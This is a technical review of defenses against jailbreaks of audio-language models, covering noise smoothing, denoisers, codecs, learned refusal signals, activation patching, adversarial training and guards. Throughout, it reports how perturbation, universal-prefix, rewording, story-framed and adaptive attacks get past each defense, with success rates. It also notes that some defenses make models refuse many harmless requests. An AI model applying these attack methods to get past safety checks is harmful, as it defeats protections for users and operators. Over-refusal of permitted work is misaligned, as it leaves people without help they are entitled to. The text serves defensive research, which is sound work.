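Louder noise does much more damage. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj used noise only about 7 to 14 dB below the speech. These are the word error rates on a standard set of audiobook recordings, with no attack:

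| Recognizer and defense | No noise | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, noise only | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech 2, speech enhancement and voting | – | 14% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech 2, trained on noise, with voting | – | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, noise only | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, speech enhancement and voting | – | 8.1% | 15% |

Training DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech and voting over 16 copies removed the entire increase in errors caused by the milder noise. An operator who can't retrain the model has to rely on enhancement and voting. With those two methods, the newer transformer's error rate was still 2.4 points higher than it was without noise.

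Recent audio-language models tolerate noise much better. In *Focus Then Listen*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mixed speech with everyday background sounds. Qwen3-Omni's word error rate rose only from 2.16% to 2.31% when the background was 10 dB quieter than the speech, and to 3.64% when the two were equally loud. White noise may be harder to handle, but *AudioJudge* (2025) found that GPT-4o-Audio kept 73% to 93% of its judgments about spoken replies when white noise was almost as loud as the speech.

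The choice of test model matters. On the noisy speech in *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio-language models, the word error rate was 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 39.9% for Qwen2-Audio. A defense may therefore degrade ordinary use less on a newer model than on Qwen2-Audio, which jailbreak researchers often use.

Loud noise affects newer models too. *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three open audio-language models, and their answers changed much more quickly once the noise was louder than about 10 dB below the input. Noise 48 or even 24 dB below the input is much quieter than that, but the louder noise in Olivier and Raj's defense reaches or exceeds that level. Training can also help. *EchoDistill* (2026) taught a model to answer noisy recordings as it would answer clean ones, which raised its accuracy on very noisy audio from 59.3% to 62.9% without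 lowering its accuracy on clean audio.

### When removing noise makes things worse

The speech-enhancement filter in Olivier and Raj's system reduced the damage done by the added noise, cutting DeepSpeech 2's error rate from 27% to 17% before any voting, but a different denoiser raised the error rate with newer recognizers.

In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested a popular neural denoiser, MetricGAN+, on 500 mock medical consultations in Indian English. They used four speech recognizers, one of them made by their own company, and ten noise conditions. Denoising increased word errors in all 40 combinations. On the original recordings, without added noise, it raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With Gaussian noise of amplitude 0.017 added, it raised the error rate from 11.2% to 57.8% for Gemini Flash 2.0 and from 16.2% to 51.1% for Whisper.

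The type of denoiser probably explains much of the difference. Olivier and Raj also tried a neural denoiser and found it worse than their classical filter, most likely because it was trained on everyday noise, not Gaussian noise. MetricGAN+ may have the same weakness. In addition, DeepSpeech 2 handled noise so badly that almost any reduction helped, whereas Gemini could already work with the noisy audio.

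Zhang and colleagues found little benefit from four other denoisers in audio-language models. On music questions with noise 10 dB louder than the music, no denoiser kept more answers unchanged than skipping denoising did, and for Qwen2.5-Omni the denoisers kept 4 to 9 percentage points fewer. An operator should therefore test the defense with noise alone before adding a denoiser.

### Delay and computation

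Adding noise takes almost no time, but voting over $n$ copies requires $n$ runs of the model. Olivier and Raj note that 16 copies usually fit in one batch, so the user may hardly notice the delay, but the operator still uses hardware that could have served other people. If a written instruction comes before the audio, the model can process it once for all the copies. It has to process everything after that separately for each copy, because the audio is different in each one.

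Combining the results also takes time. In Olivier and Raj's tests, the time for word-by-word voting grew faster than the number of copies. Voting took negligible time with 16 copies but was impractical with more than 50, partly because the software didn't use a graphics processor.

For a spoken reply, the wait before the first word matters most. An undefended assistant can start talking as soon as it has generated a few words, while a system that votes on complete answers has to finish generating them first. At 50 tokens a second, a 150-token answer means three seconds of silence. If the judge can detect a refusal from the first 20 tokens, the wait falls to 0.4 seconds plus the time the judge takes to run.

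Diffusion purification delays the start of the language model. Each step needs the output of the previous one, so five steps take about five times as long as one, no matter how many processors the operator has. Purifying 11 copies for a vote, at five steps each, takes 55 runs of the diffusion network.

Some cleaning steps are also hard to apply while the person is still speaking. Adding noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio requires the average level of the speech, which isn't known until the person finishes. A running estimate is unreliable for the first few words, and an attacker can influence it. Filters and conventional codecs need only a few hundredths of a second of sound at a time. A diffusion model that works on one-second pieces can clean the earlier pieces while the person talks and only the last one afterwards. This delay is acceptable for a single question but not for a model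 that must detect interruptions, because each interruption would reach the model up to a second late.

### Speakers who lose the most

Voice systems already serve some people worse than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 on spoken comprehension questions with no defense in place and found 93.8% accuracy for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones.

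Noise can widen such gaps. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) added background noise at 10 dB to recordings from volunteers and transcribed them with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a speech recognizer built on a language model.

| Accent | Recordings | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
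| English (England) | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% |

The average increase in error rate across all the recordings is roughly 2 points, which hides the 3.5-point increase for Indian and African accents. The ratio between the error rates of the worst and best groups can also mislead. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording, that ratio shrank for every model because all the groups did badly. An evaluator should therefore report each group's error rate with and without the defense.

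Error-rate gaps between groups tend to look larger in small samples because of chance. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), a study of speaker verification, the average gap between women and men grew from 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points when Gaussian noise was added at 25 dB, but the noisy test had 555 trials per group, compared with 5,000 in the clean test.

Codecs may do more harm than quiet noise. On African-accented conversations, Okocha and Grant found that Whisper's word error rate rose from 17.3% without a codec to 29.4% with EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, 30.3% at 12 and 37.3% at 3. Only the settings at or below 12 kilobits per second reliably stopped the "Hey Qwen" clip.

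These losses may be overstated. For another neural codec, DAC, the study reports error rates of both 29.7% and 21.2%, apparently for the same setting and 49 recordings. It also has no comparison group of other speakers, so it doesn't prove that codecs degrade African-accented speech more than other speech. Retraining about 1% of DAC's parameters on 35 hours of African-accented speech, without changing the language model, lowered the error rate from 21.2% to 17.8%, almost the same as without a codec.

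Noise of a fixed strength degrades quiet speech more than loud speech. Someone whose speech has a quarter of the usual amplitude gets a signal-to-noise ratio 12 dB lower. *Back to Basics* (2026) explains that aging can make a voice quieter and breathier, so older people are more likely to be affected. Scaling every recording to the same level corrects for loudness but not breathiness.

Faint defensive noise barely degrades recordings that are already noisy. If street noise is 10 dB below the speech, adding defensive noise 24 dB below the speech lowers the speech-to-noise ratio only to 9.8 dB. Adding it at 10 dB below lowers the ratio to 7 dB, where the performance of the models Zhang and colleagues tested was already falling quickly. The effect of neural codecs is harder to predict. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) found that some handle noisy speech much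 worse than others, and that good results on clean speech don't always carry over to noisy speech.

Cleaning only the recordings that need it would leave many users unaffected. In *DENOASR*, Rai (2024) denoised only speech that scored below an intelligibility threshold, which narrowed the gap in word errors between men and women. This works less well as a defense, because a quiet adversarial perturbation leaves the speech intelligible, so the recording would not be cleaned.

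### Tasks that need more than the words

Denoising can change a model's answers even when the recording is already clean, and it affects questions about music and environmental sounds more than questions about speech. Zhang and colleagues ran their four denoisers on clean recordings and counted how many multiple-choice answers changed. Depending on the model and the denoiser, 3% to 10% changed for speech, 8% to 21% for environmental sounds and 5% to 23% for music. Some of these changes may have been corrections.

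The denoisers in this test mostly came from speech research, and a tool built to isolate speech will treat a barking dog or a failing engine as noise. Yin and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting the recording into speech and other sounds. A language model uses the user's written instruction to select which part to emphasize, and the system then mixes some of the original recording back in. This improved Qwen3-Omni's recognition of sounds that competed with speech, but it depends on the language model selecting the right part. On questions about non-speech sounds, GPT-5.2 did so 48% of the time and Qwen3-8B never did. In a voice assistant, the instruction is usually in the recording itself, so the system would first have to transcribe it.

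Some codecs preserve the speaker's identity better than others. In Okocha and Grant's tests on conversations, a speaker verification system had an error rate of 0% after DAC, 0.3% to 2% after EnCodec and 16% after one setting of WavTokenizer. People may notice less of a change, since listeners in *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) could still recognize speakers and accents after a codec had clearly reduced the sound quality. *Voxlect* (2025) found that dialect classifiers lost little accuracy with Gaussian noise at 15 or 25 dB, so moderate noise seems fairly safe for this kind of information.

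There seems to be no comparable test of whether audio-language models still recognize emotion after purification. Purification may make this harder, because pitch carries much of the emotion in a voice and codecs can distort it. In Okocha and Grant's study, the codecs that distorted pitch most also tended to cause the most word errors. A service that responds to how people sound needs its own test, such as whether the model can still distinguish the same sentence spoken calmly and in distress.

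### Weighing the losses against the attacks

Each percentage point of lost helpfulness means 10,000 more failed answers per million harmless requests. For S-Mistral-FT, noise at 60 dB would cause about 80,000 more failed answers per million. The same noise lowered attack success from 93.9% to 5.8% against an attacker who didn't expect it. If one request in 10,000 contains such an attack, a million requests include 100 attacks, and the noise stops about 88 of them.

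More generally, let $a$ be the share of requests that contain an optimized attack, $b$ the drop in attack success and $c$ the drop in helpfulness. The number of helpful answers lost for each attack stopped is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,c}{a\,b}.$$

The next table applies this to two of Peri and colleagues' results. For the informed attacker, it uses the 24 dB experiment on S-FlanT5, where the noise lowered attack success by 22.7 points. There is no helpfulness figure for 24 dB, so the table substitutes the 12-point loss measured at 30 dB.

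| Share of requests with an attack | S-Mistral-FT, attacker unaware | S-FlanT5, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 530 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 910 | 5,300 |

An operator facing the lower attack rate should add the noise only if one successful attack is worse than about 900 failed answers, or 5,300 if attackers know about the defense. That could be true of an assistant that can move money or unlock doors. The noise is harder to justify for an assistant that only answers questions, especially if the harmful information is easy to find elsewhere. Some failed answers also do little harm, because the user can ask again.

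This calculation leaves out harmful answers caused by the noise itself. For S-Mistral-FT, the three-draw results imply that a single draw of noise at 60 dB makes the model answer between 1.7% and 5% of the plain harmful recordings it had handled safely. Suppose that one request in 100 is plainly harmful and that, as in the experiment, the model handles 84% of those safely without noise. The noise would then produce roughly 140 to 420 new harmful answers per million requests, more than the 88 attacks it stops. The net effect could be smaller, because the noise might also turn some harmful answers into refusals, which the experiment didn't measure.

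A newer model might lose only one point of helpfulness, which would bring the 910 in the table down to about 110. An evaluator would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the noise spoils 3% of answers and improves 2%.

Operators can also reduce the number of helpful answers lost by applying the defense selectively. If half of the attacks occur in 5% of sessions, such as those where the user has just had several requests refused, cleaning only those sessions loses a tenth as many helpful answers per attack stopped as cleaning every session. The other half of the attacks would still reach the model without being cleaned.

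## Choosing between input cleaning, training and other safeguards

An operator who finds that cleaning costs too much, or stops too little, can turn to other safeguards. They differ in what they require:

- Noise, filters, codecs and transcription need only the incoming audio, so they also suit a customer who rents a model.
- A written safety instruction needs control over the text that accompanies the recording.
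- A guard needs a separate model that checks the request, the reply or both.
- A learned protective signal needs the model's weights once, to compute gradients, and almost no computation afterwards.
- Changing the model's internal activations needs access to its layers on every request.
- Adversarial training needs the weights, a set of harmful requests and enough computing power to keep attacking the model while training it.

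At best, cleaning makes the model respond as it would have to the plain request, so cleaning doesn't help if the model would have answered that request anyway. Most of the alternatives try to make the model refuse more often. They can therefore also work against stories and other attacks that rely on wording, but they risk making the model refuse harmless requests too.

### A learned signal compared with ordinary cleaning

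The broadest comparison that includes ordinary audio transformations comes from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*. Their own defense adds one fixed pattern to the log-mel spectrogram of every recording. It works like an adversarial perturbation in reverse, because the researchers optimized it to make the model refuse:

1. Take 50 harmful requests and apply three attacks to them.
2. For each mel band $f$, measure how strongly small changes affect the probability of a standard refusal ($g^s_f$) and the accuracy of a speech recognizer ($g^a_f$).
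3. Keep the 48 bands, out of 128, with the highest ratio $g^s_f / g^a_f$.
4. Optimize a single pattern in those bands that makes the refusal as likely as possible across all the attacked recordings.

Choosing the bands this way mostly protects ordinary speech. On Qwen2-Audio, a pattern covering all 128 bands raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%, while one restricted to the chosen bands raised it only to 8.7%. Chen, Kim and colleagues also tested whether the chosen bands matter more than random ones to an attacker's perturbation, but their test was too small to tell.

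Jin and colleagues compared the pattern with three transformations: Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, smoothing with a short moving average, and resampling to 14 kHz and back. They also tested prompts that remind the model to be responsible and prompts that show it examples of refusals. The table gives their results for Qwen2-Audio. The first three attacks work through sound and the next two through wording. The last column is another model's rating, from 1 to 10, of the answers to ordinary requests.

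| Defense | Added noise clip (AdvWave) | Perturbation (AdvWave-P) | Universal prefix | Rewritten requests (PAIR) | Persuasive prompts | Word error rate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 6.9% | 6.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.7% | 13.6% | 18.1% | 40.4% | 50.3% | 12.1% | 5.65 |
| Smoothing | 7.1% | 29.2% | 46.7% | 40.6% | 49.7% | 8.7% | 5.55 |
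| Resampling | 10.6% | 34.8% | 8.6% | 43.9% | 45.5% | 7.9% | 5.85 |
| Safety reminder | 27.5% | 38.3% | 41.0% | 25.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 5.64 |
| Examples of refusals | 64.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 15.8% | 6.16 |
| ALMGuard | 3.1% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 8.7% | 5.69 |

Plain noise did almost as well as ALMGuard against two of the three sound-based attacks, but it caused more word errors. None of the transformations did much against the attacks that rely on wording, and the prompts worked better against those. The researchers suspect that the reminder's word error rate was 33% because the model was refusing ordinary requests to transcribe speech.

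Results on the other three models were more mixed. On LLaMA-Omni, noise reduced AdvWave's success rate only from 78% to 55%, while ALMGuard reduced it to 3%. In tests by Chen, Kim and colleagues, LLaMA-Omni answered 41% of harmful requests even without an attack, so removing the attack could not have helped much. A defense that pushes the model toward refusal could improve it far more.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the newest of the four models, the learned signal's advantage over smoothing nearly disappeared. Across six attacks, the success rate averaged 36.9% without a defense, 24.0% with smoothing and 20.7% with ALMGuard. Smoothing barely changed the quality of ordinary answers (7.26 to 7.23), but ALMGuard lowered it to 6.02 because the researchers had to use all 128 bands on this model. An operator could reasonably prefer smoothing in this case.

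Noise also made some attacks more successful. It raised the success rate of persuasive prompts against Qwen2.5-Omni from 77.9% to 83.5%, a difference of eight prompts out of 145. On a fourth model, Lyra-Base, an attack that puts harmful examples before the request succeeded 55.2% of the time with noise and 42.7% without it.

All of these figures are for attackers who didn't know about the defenses. In a separate test on LLaMA-Omni, Jin and colleagues optimized AdvWave with each defense in place. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against every transformation and prompt, and about two thirds of the time against ALMGuard, up from 3%. It did even better against smoothing than against the undefended model, perhaps because optimizing through the transformation made the attack more robust. ALMGuard still did best, but its resistance to informed attackers is too weak to be a reason for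 choosing it over noise.

### Changing activations inside the model

Djanibekov and colleagues compared noise and denoising with changes to the model's internal activations. Their main method, activation patching, assumes that a perturbation acts mostly through a small share of sensitive neurons:

1. Run the model on the recording and on a clean version of it.
2. Measure how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, averaged over time.
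3. Run the recording again, but give the most affected neurons (5% to 20% of them) their values from the clean version.

Activation patching is partly a form of input cleaning, because a deployed system has no clean version of the audio and would have to use a denoised copy. The researchers say their defenses need three times the usual amount of inference, plus running the denoiser.

Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio gave safe replies to 20.5% of the attacked recordings, and a language model rated its answers to ordinary requests at 6.77 out of 10. Denoising alone raised the share of safe replies to 99.2% but lowered the rating to 6.28. Adding the quietest white noise gave 97.6% safe replies and a rating of 5.96. Patching 20% of the neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model gave 99.1% and 6.83, so it did not seem to make the answers less useful. All three defenses raised the word error rate on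 clean speech, from 2.6% to 3.4% with denoising, 3.7% with patching and 7.3% with noise.

No single version of the patching defense produced both of those results, because the researchers patched from the real clean recordings when they measured safety and from denoised copies when they measured usefulness. Patching from a denoised copy would probably stop the same attacks, since denoising worked well by itself. But if a perturbation survives the denoiser, it will also be in the copy used to correct it.

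The comparison also puts noise at a disadvantage. If the quietest setting means uniform noise of up to 5/255 of full amplitude, the noise is only about 13 dB below speech of typical amplitude 0.05. SpeechGuard got most of its protection with noise 48 to 60 dB below the speech. Djanibekov and colleagues tested only louder noise, and quieter noise might have stopped the same attacks with less damage to ordinary answers.

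The attacker had the model's weights and up to 1,000 optimization steps, but optimized against the undefended model, so the attacks were not adaptive. The researchers argue that if a defense withstands an attacker with full access to the model, it also withstands weaker attackers. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the denoiser and the patching.

Their phrase-matching judge could also give a broken model a high safety score. Adding a constant to 0.1% of the audio encoder's activations produced a safety score of 100%, but it also raised the word error rate to 86%.

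### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse recordings that contain a perturbation, instead of removing the perturbation. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two small speech models whose language models were Flan-T5-large (800 million parameters) and Flan-T5-XL (3 billion).

Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ a harmful spoken question and $L$ the loss, which is low when a given reply is likely. Training first plays the attacker and then corrects the model:

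$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{comply}}\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y_{\text{refuse}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attack is only approximate, with 30 steps for the smaller model and 50 for the larger one. After each pass through the harmful questions, the researchers trained on a pass of ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

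The training used 4 hours of synthetic harmful speech (6,600 recordings) and up to 150 hours of ordinary questions (160,000 recordings). With 50 attack steps per harmful recording, one pass through the harmful speech takes 330,000 gradient computations just to make the perturbations, about twice the number of recordings in a pass through the ordinary questions. The training updated only a small set of added weights and ran on eight graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each.

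These tests were adaptive, unlike most tests of cleaning, because the attacker had the finished model's weights. Before any safety training, the larger model gave unsafe answers to 87.9% of attacked questions. Ordinary safety training on the same harmful questions reduced this to 51.5%, and adversarial training reduced it to 28.8%. For the smaller model, the best adversarial training lowered the rate by a similar amount, from 92.4% with ordinary safety training to 66.7%, which was still more than twice the larger model's rate.

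The mix of data made a large difference. With 25 hours of ordinary questions instead of 150, the larger model gave unsafe answers to 81.8% of attacked questions, a higher rate than with ordinary safety training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours. An operator can't assume that a mix that works for one model will work for another.

There were only 66 test questions, so the gap between 51.5% and 28.8% is 15 questions. The judge also flagged only 65% of the answers that people labeled unsafe, so the true rates are probably higher. Dividing by 0.65 would raise 28.8% to 44%, but it would also raise the rate for the model without safety training to an impossible 135%. The judge's error rate must have differed between models, so the exact benefit is uncertain.

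Alexos and colleagues designed their training to preserve helpfulness but didn't measure whether it did. They report no results for how often the model answers harmless requests helpfully or how often it refuses them. Their relevance score rose from 83% to 86%, but it covers only replies to harmful questions under attack, and a refusal can be relevant.

The attacks were also much like those used in training, with perturbations more than 50 dB below the speech. The informed attacker in SpeechGuard beat added noise by making the perturbation far louder, and nobody has reported whether that works against these trained models. The training study also doesn't test attacks that use audible sounds or persuasive stories, or compare training with adding noise.

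*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo an audio model's safety training and make it comply with harmful requests. Adding a written safety instruction brought jailbreak success close to zero on one standard set of requests. Operators should repeat safety tests after every fine-tuning run, even when its purpose is unrelated to safety.

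### Using risk signals inside the model

Retraining the whole model may be unnecessary if it already represents the danger in a request but answers anyway. To test for this, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, trained a simple classifier at every layer of six audio-language models to separate harmless requests from harmful ones that had succeeded as jailbreaks. The classifiers worked well in the middle and later layers, even though the models had almost no chance of replying with refusal words.

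AEGIS uses this gap. A small network reads one middle layer and gives the request a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, small adapters in the later layers change each hidden state $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h)),$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from training and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The system raises $\alpha$ until the output meets a test for refusal.

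Averaged over the six models and three sets of jailbreaks, unsafe replies fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included part of the test collection, and to 2.6% when it excluded that collection. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests rose by 6.3 points in the first case. On Qwen2-Audio, these refusals rose by 5.3 points when the adapters acted only on suspicious requests, compared with 21.9 points when they acted on every request.

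Liao and colleagues also tested six other defenses on Qwen2-Audio, one of which replaced the recording with a Whisper transcript. On jailbreaks hidden in conversations between several speakers, this reduced unsafe replies from 42.5% to 3.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.4 points. On text jailbreaks read aloud, it barely changed the rate of unsafe replies (12.6% to 12.2%). On a selection from JALMBench, unsafe replies rose from 16.7% to 31.1%. Liao and colleagues don't explain the increase. Whisper may have correctly transcribed some requests that Qwen2-Audio had misrecognized, making them easier to answer.

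SARSteer, which pushes activations toward refusal, reduced the rate of unsafe replies to between 4.4% and 26.9% on the three sets, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 41.6 percentage points. ALMGuard didn't reduce unsafe replies on any of the sets. They consist mainly of unusual wording, voices and conversations, and seem to contain few if any perturbations optimized against the model, so they hardly test ALMGuard on the attacks it handles best.

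The comparison doesn't test noise, filters or codecs. Liao and colleagues also list adaptive attacks as untested. An attacker who has the weights could try to keep the risk score low while optimizing for a harmful answer, so AEGIS needs to be tested against this attack before anyone treats 0.4% as its failure rate against a determined attacker. AEGIS also can't protect a model if the operator can't access its internal layers.

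### Guards, instructions and moderation

Customers of a hosted model can still add instructions and checks around it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the VoiceShield guard worked well against attacks that cleaning handles poorly. It reduced the success rate of openly stated jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, and of jailbreaks framed as stories from 37.6% to 16.2%. It hardly helped when the attacker hid the request in harmless material (16.5% to 15.2%).

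The guard took 0.14 seconds per request. For requests that all the models rejected, it cut the average total time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the larger model. A written instruction did better than the guard against most attacks, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

The results in *JALMBench* are less favorable to general-purpose moderation. The version that Peng and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 has more than 245,000 recordings and covers twelve models, eight attacks and five defenses. The researchers tested mitigations at the prompt and response levels and found that existing moderation methods improved security only slightly. They call for defenses designed for audio-language models. Output checks may still help, but an operator shouldn't assume that a moderation model built for text will catch most of what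 gets past the audio model.

### Why results from different papers don't give a ranking

When noise is added to Qwen2-Audio's input, the attack success rate still varies widely between studies. It was 2.4% in Djanibekov and colleagues' experiment, 13.6% for AdvWave-P in Jin and colleagues', and 91% for the universal perturbation in *GRM*. The first two probably used noise of similar loudness. Most of the variation must come from differences in the attacks, requests and judges, so the study with the lowest rate didn't necessarily add noise in the best way.

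ALMGuard's results vary just as much. Its designers report an average attack success rate of 4.6% for AdvWave across four models, while Liao and colleagues found no benefit on any of their three test sets. Both results can be correct because the attacks differed and Liao and colleagues retrained the defense on their own data.

The results for adversarial training (28.8% unsafe answers) and for noise against an informed attacker in SpeechGuard (68.2% success) can't be compared directly, even though both experiments used Flan-T5-XL. The attacker in SpeechGuard could take larger steps and twice as many of them, and the questions, judges and ways of counting also differed. To find out which defense is stronger, someone would have to run the same attack on both systems, with the same limits.

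Even one judge can treat defended and undefended replies differently. Chen, Kim and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it missed 13% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of failed ones. Correcting for these errors raised their estimate of the undefended attack's success rate from 77% to about 87%. They didn't apply the correction to results after deleting part of the perturbation, because it would have given a negative success rate. A defender should have people label replies with and without the defense before relying on small differences.

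### Combining safeguards

An operator who can retrain the model should train it on the noise it will receive. The training set needs both harmful and harmless requests, because the noise can weaken refusals as well as cause mishearings. One possible objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{harmful}}+\delta^*+n),\, y_{\text{refuse}}\big) + L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{harmless}}+n),\, y_{\text{help}}\big)\Big],$$

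where $n$ is freshly drawn noise and $\delta^*$ is a perturbation optimized for its average effect under that noise. Without $\delta^*$, this is ordinary training on noisy speech, which greatly reduced the cost of smoothing in speech recognition. Alexos and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with defenses that have provable guarantees, which would include smoothing, but nobody seems to have tested the combination on an audio-language model.

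Someone who can't retrain the model can run it on both the original and the cleaned recording, and answer only if it complies with both. If the model answers the original but refuses the cleaned version, a perturbation may have caused the first answer, and the system can log the recording as a possible attack. If it refuses the original but answers the cleaned version, the cleaning has probably weakened a valid refusal. Because the system refuses whenever the two results disagree, noise can no longer turn a refusal into a harmful answer, which is one of the main objections to using it.

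This rule doubles the number of model runs and adds refusals. If the model refuses 17% of harmless requests in each version, the combined refusal rate is between 17% (if it refuses the same requests in both) and 34% (if it refuses none of the same requests). An attacker who knows about the defense can optimize for both versions at once, as the adaptive attack on WaveGuard did.

Cleaning the audio preserves harmful words, so the operator also needs an output check that examines what the speaker asked for and what the model is about to say. If the check reads the written reply, the attacker's sound doesn't reach it directly. It should compare the reply with a transcript of the request, since a short answer may look harmless out of context. In Feng and colleagues' setup, a language model took 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to judge a typical reply, a noticeable delay in a spoken conversation unless the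 system checks the reply in parts.

Multiplying failure rates makes a combination of input cleaning and output checking look better than it is. Suppose cleaning lets 10% of perturbations through and the output check misses 20% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 2% of these attacks succeed. But cleaning doesn't stop a harmful request framed as a story, so 20% of those attacks succeed. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for cases where both layers fail.

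### Whether to keep cleaning as a cheap layer

The argument for keeping input cleaning is strongest when an operator can't change the model. Noise and resampling take little computation and no training data, and they can disable attack files made for an undefended model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Gaussian noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 26.4% to 1.4% without lowering the quality of ordinary answers. Reusing an existing file takes much less skill than designing a new attack, so blocking reused files is useful even if experts can get through.

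But a step that takes little compute may still make the model less useful. The same noise nearly doubled the word error rate on Qwen2-Audio, and on some models it made attacks based on wording more successful. Cleaning also adds little if another safeguard already stops the same attacks. Evaluations should therefore measure how harmful answers and failed harmless requests change when cleaning is added to the safeguards already in place. Nobody seems to have published that measurement for a layered audio system.

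Cleaning seems most worthwhile for an assistant that can take actions and hears sound from people other than its user, since it may force an attack to be loud enough for the user to notice. For a service where most jailbreak attempts come from the users themselves, better refusals and output checks should come first. The operator can then keep a mild transformation if it doesn't weaken refusals or noticeably harm ordinary answers on that particular model. Otherwise the operator should remove it, since its benefit against attackers who know about it is too uncertain to make up for a measured loss.
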